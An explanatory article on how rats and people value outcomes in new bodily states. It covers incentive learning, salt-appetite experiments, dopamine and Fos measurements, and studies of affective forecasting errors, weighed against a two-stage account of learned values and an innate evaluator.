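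An animal has to experience an outcome in a new state before its planned actions reflect the outcome's new value. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which well-fed rats pressed a lever for one of two foods they had never had before. When the rats were later hungry, they pressed no more than rats that were still well fed, unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. The effect also occurs when a need disappears. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022), rats that learned to press for food when hungry don't immediately press less when they are full. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) extended the research to mice, which also had to encounter sugar in the new state.

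In one experiment, thirsty rats did press more for sugar solution straight away, but the solution was very dilute. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs. They suggested that the dilute solution tasted like water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. If so, the rats were applying the reward they had learned for water to a similar drink, rather than calling an evaluator.

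The table compares the main results.

| What the rat can do | Change in its needs | Does it adjust before tasting the food or drink in the new state? |
|---|---|---|
| Approach a lever that comes before salt | Normal to short of sodium | Yes |
| Choose the compartment where it drank salt | Normal to short of sodium | Yes |
| Press a lever for sugar solution | Hungry to thirsty | No |
| Press a lever for very dilute sugar solution | Hungry to thirsty | Yes |
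| Press a lever for food | Hungry to full | No |
| Open the flap in front of the food | Hungry to full | Yes |

### Cues, actions and delays

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the difference by distinguishing responses to cues from planned actions. A cue brings the expected taste to mind, and the current state of the brain and body determines how attractive that taste is. Planning an action involves searching through possible futures, and the value assigned to the outcome of each may come from memories of similar outcomes. The salt rats had only bad memories of strong salt, so a search based on memory would give them no reason to expect it to be good. Tasting it in their new state would give them the missing value.

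This also explains why the kind of food isn't decisive. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier studies, rats newly short of sodium didn't work for salt until they had tasted it in that state.

Byrnes puts more weight on delay. In the salt experiment, the lever withdrew after eight seconds and the squirt came immediately. A rat that presses a lever for a drink still has to walk to the tray and open a flap. He proposes that expectations of a particular taste extend only a few seconds or steps ahead, while a learned prediction of how good things will be extends much further. The innate circuit would therefore receive no signal about a drink that is still several steps away.

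The flap provides some evidence for this. Rats that had learned to press the lever when hungry kept pressing it when full, but seldom went on to open the flap. Opening the flap is also an action, yet the rats did not need to taste the food again to stop doing it. The smell of food near the flap could have caused the difference, but a later study that varied the delay more carefully found that tasting mattered only slightly for almost immediate results and more for distant ones.

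In a 1983 experiment, however, rats newly short of sodium did press a lever more without tasting salt again. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had salt water behind one door and pure water behind another. For some rats, the lever opened the salt door and the water door opened by itself. For the others, the doors were switched. When both doors were sealed, the two groups pressed equally often, so the pressing didn't depend on whether the lever had brought them salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, that the resulting motivation had no particular target, and that the lever was an obvious thing to try.

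An experiment in which pressing a lever squirts salt directly into the rat's mouth could distinguish these explanations. If delay is decisive, a rat newly short of sodium should press at once, but if planned actions depend on remembered values, it should have to taste the salt first.

Dickinson experienced something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He didn't feel sick until he saw the stalls, and he gagged when he tasted a piece. He had kept planning with watermelon's old value until he encountered the fruit again.

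### How people predict their feelings

People can imagine events much further ahead. In *Prospection* (2007), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argue that we predict our feelings by simulating an event and noticing how we react. If imagining a dentist's drill makes someone wince, they expect the real drill to be unpleasant. This is close to calling the evaluator on an imagined state.

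Gilbert and Wilson list four ways in which it goes wrong:

- **The simulation is unrepresentative.** People build it from memories, and the easiest events to remember are often extreme. Someone who imagines missing a train may recall the worst time it happened.
- **It contains only the essentials.** Someone looking forward to the theatre may imagine the play but not the search for a parking space.
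- **It is too short.** People imagine the first moments after good or bad news and leave out the months in which they get used to it.
- **It has the wrong context.** Hungry people expect to enjoy spaghetti for breakfast the next day more than they will.

The first three are errors in the imagined scene, like those of a dynamics model, and a perfect evaluator would not correct them. The spaghetti error can occur even if the person imagines the meal perfectly, because they react to it with today's hunger instead of tomorrow's. They are doing current-evaluator planning by accident. The salt rats also reacted according to their present need, but this was the right need to use because the salt was due within seconds.

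*A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023) tested Gilbert and Wilson's account with scenes in virtual reality. Participants predicted stronger emotions than they then felt. Their predictions of their arousal were related to measured bodily responses. The study reports this relation as partial support for the account and suggests that other factors in the simulation also contribute to the errors.

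### How large the errors are

The *impact bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect us. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (2021) lists examples involving elections, football, break-ups and Christmas, but notes problems with the methods used. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (2022), people predicted how they would feel if someone accepted their offer to divide a resource. In the first of two studies, they expected a happiness of 7.05 and reported 6.35. Across both studies, and for good and bad outcomes, they overestimated their feelings by 0.34 to 0.64 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

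Some of the published bias may come from the questions studies ask. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022) summarises an argument by Linda Levine and colleagues that people predict their feelings about an event quite accurately, but studies compare these predictions with how people feel in general. Someone may be as upset about an election as they expected and still feel good in general. Wilson and Gilbert have defended the evidence for the bias, and the dispute continues.

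Researchers have also looked mainly for errors in how people predict their feelings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) reports that 66 percent of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "bias" or "failure" in their titles. Some studies, however, find that people underestimate their feelings or predict them accurately. *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?* (2020) found no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate. When students predicted how they would feel while studying, about two thirds of the predictions were within half a point of the feelings they later reported.

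In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people in Australia to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how they would feel over the next day and the next week. The participants then rated their feelings up to nine times a day, and again from memory at the end of each day and of the week. The table shows the average prediction minus the average rating.

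| Prediction | Compared with ratings in the moment | Compared with ratings from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings tomorrow | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Negative feelings tomorrow | +5.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Positive feelings next week | +3.3 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| Negative feelings next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

People make small errors when they predict how they will feel the next day. Their predictions were closer to how they remembered feeling than to how they had felt in the moment, perhaps because people use memory both to predict their feelings and to look back on them. If so, they may partly be using a learned model of their own reactions.

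A constant overestimate doesn't change how options rank, so it matters less for people's choices than whether higher predictions go with better days. Moeck and colleagues found that they did. But when people expected a day to be 10 points more positive than usual for them, it was on average only 2.6 points more positive. A person who took their predictions at face value would exaggerate the differences between days, and should shrink the predicted differences, as Smith and Winkler recommend for noisy estimates.

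In a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to each morning and rated it in the evening. On a scale from 1 to 5, they expected on average 0.16 points more negative feeling and 0.15 points less positive feeling than they later reported. In 176 of the 703 evening surveys, they said that the event had not gone at all as expected. Moeck and colleagues excluded 28 of these because the event never happened. In the others, people may have predicted their feelings wrongly because they imagined the wrong event. The average errors don't separate this cause from misjudging how they would react to the event they imagined.

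### How well a mixed design fits

A mixed design explains rats' behavior better than either pure design when a taste is seconds away. Rats with only learned rewards would have avoided the salt lever, and rats that could query their evaluator about any plan would have pressed for sugar solution the first time they were thirsty. The rats seem to learn what is coming and use a fixed circuit to score it when it is close, but to rely on remembered values for plans with more steps.

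Brain measurements are consistent with this. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the activity of dopamine neurons fell below normal when well-fed rats tasted salt. When the rats were short of sodium, the same taste raised their activity above the peaks seen for sugar. The reaction to real salt therefore depends on need, as the two-stage account requires.

The salt lever also affected the brain before any salt arrived. Robinson and Berridge used 21 other rats to measure Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, Fos was 1,700 percent higher in rats that saw the lever while short of sodium than in normal rats. It rose by more than 450 percent in the area that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. Dayan and Berridge note that the need for salt alone produced no significant increase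 there.

In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that a cue for food triggered less dopamine release after rats had eaten their fill, even though the rats had not experienced the cue and the food together again. Their overall results suggested that dopamine release reflects both stored values and predictions from a model.

*Could a 'sodium switch' in our brains help curb our high-salt diets?* (2026), from the Florey, an Australian brain research institute, describes cells in mice that influence salt appetite only when sodium is low. These cells could be part of the circuit Byrnes has in mind, but their role in salt appetite doesn't show that they score imagined salt.

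The evidence for people is weaker. Studies of predicted feelings mostly compare a prediction with a later rating, so they don't show whether someone reacted to an imagined scene or remembered how similar events had felt. The spaghetti error suggests that current bodily states affect predictions, but a learned model that takes hunger as an input could make the same mistake.

Even the salt result could be explained entirely by learned rewards. Byrnes notes that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of sodium while growing up, and that their feed probably tasted slightly salty. They could then have learned that a little salt is good when the body needs it, and extended this to a very strong solution. He considers this explanation less likely than his two-stage account but worth testing. An experimenter could test it by repeating the experiment with rats whose sodium levels had been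 kept steady from birth.
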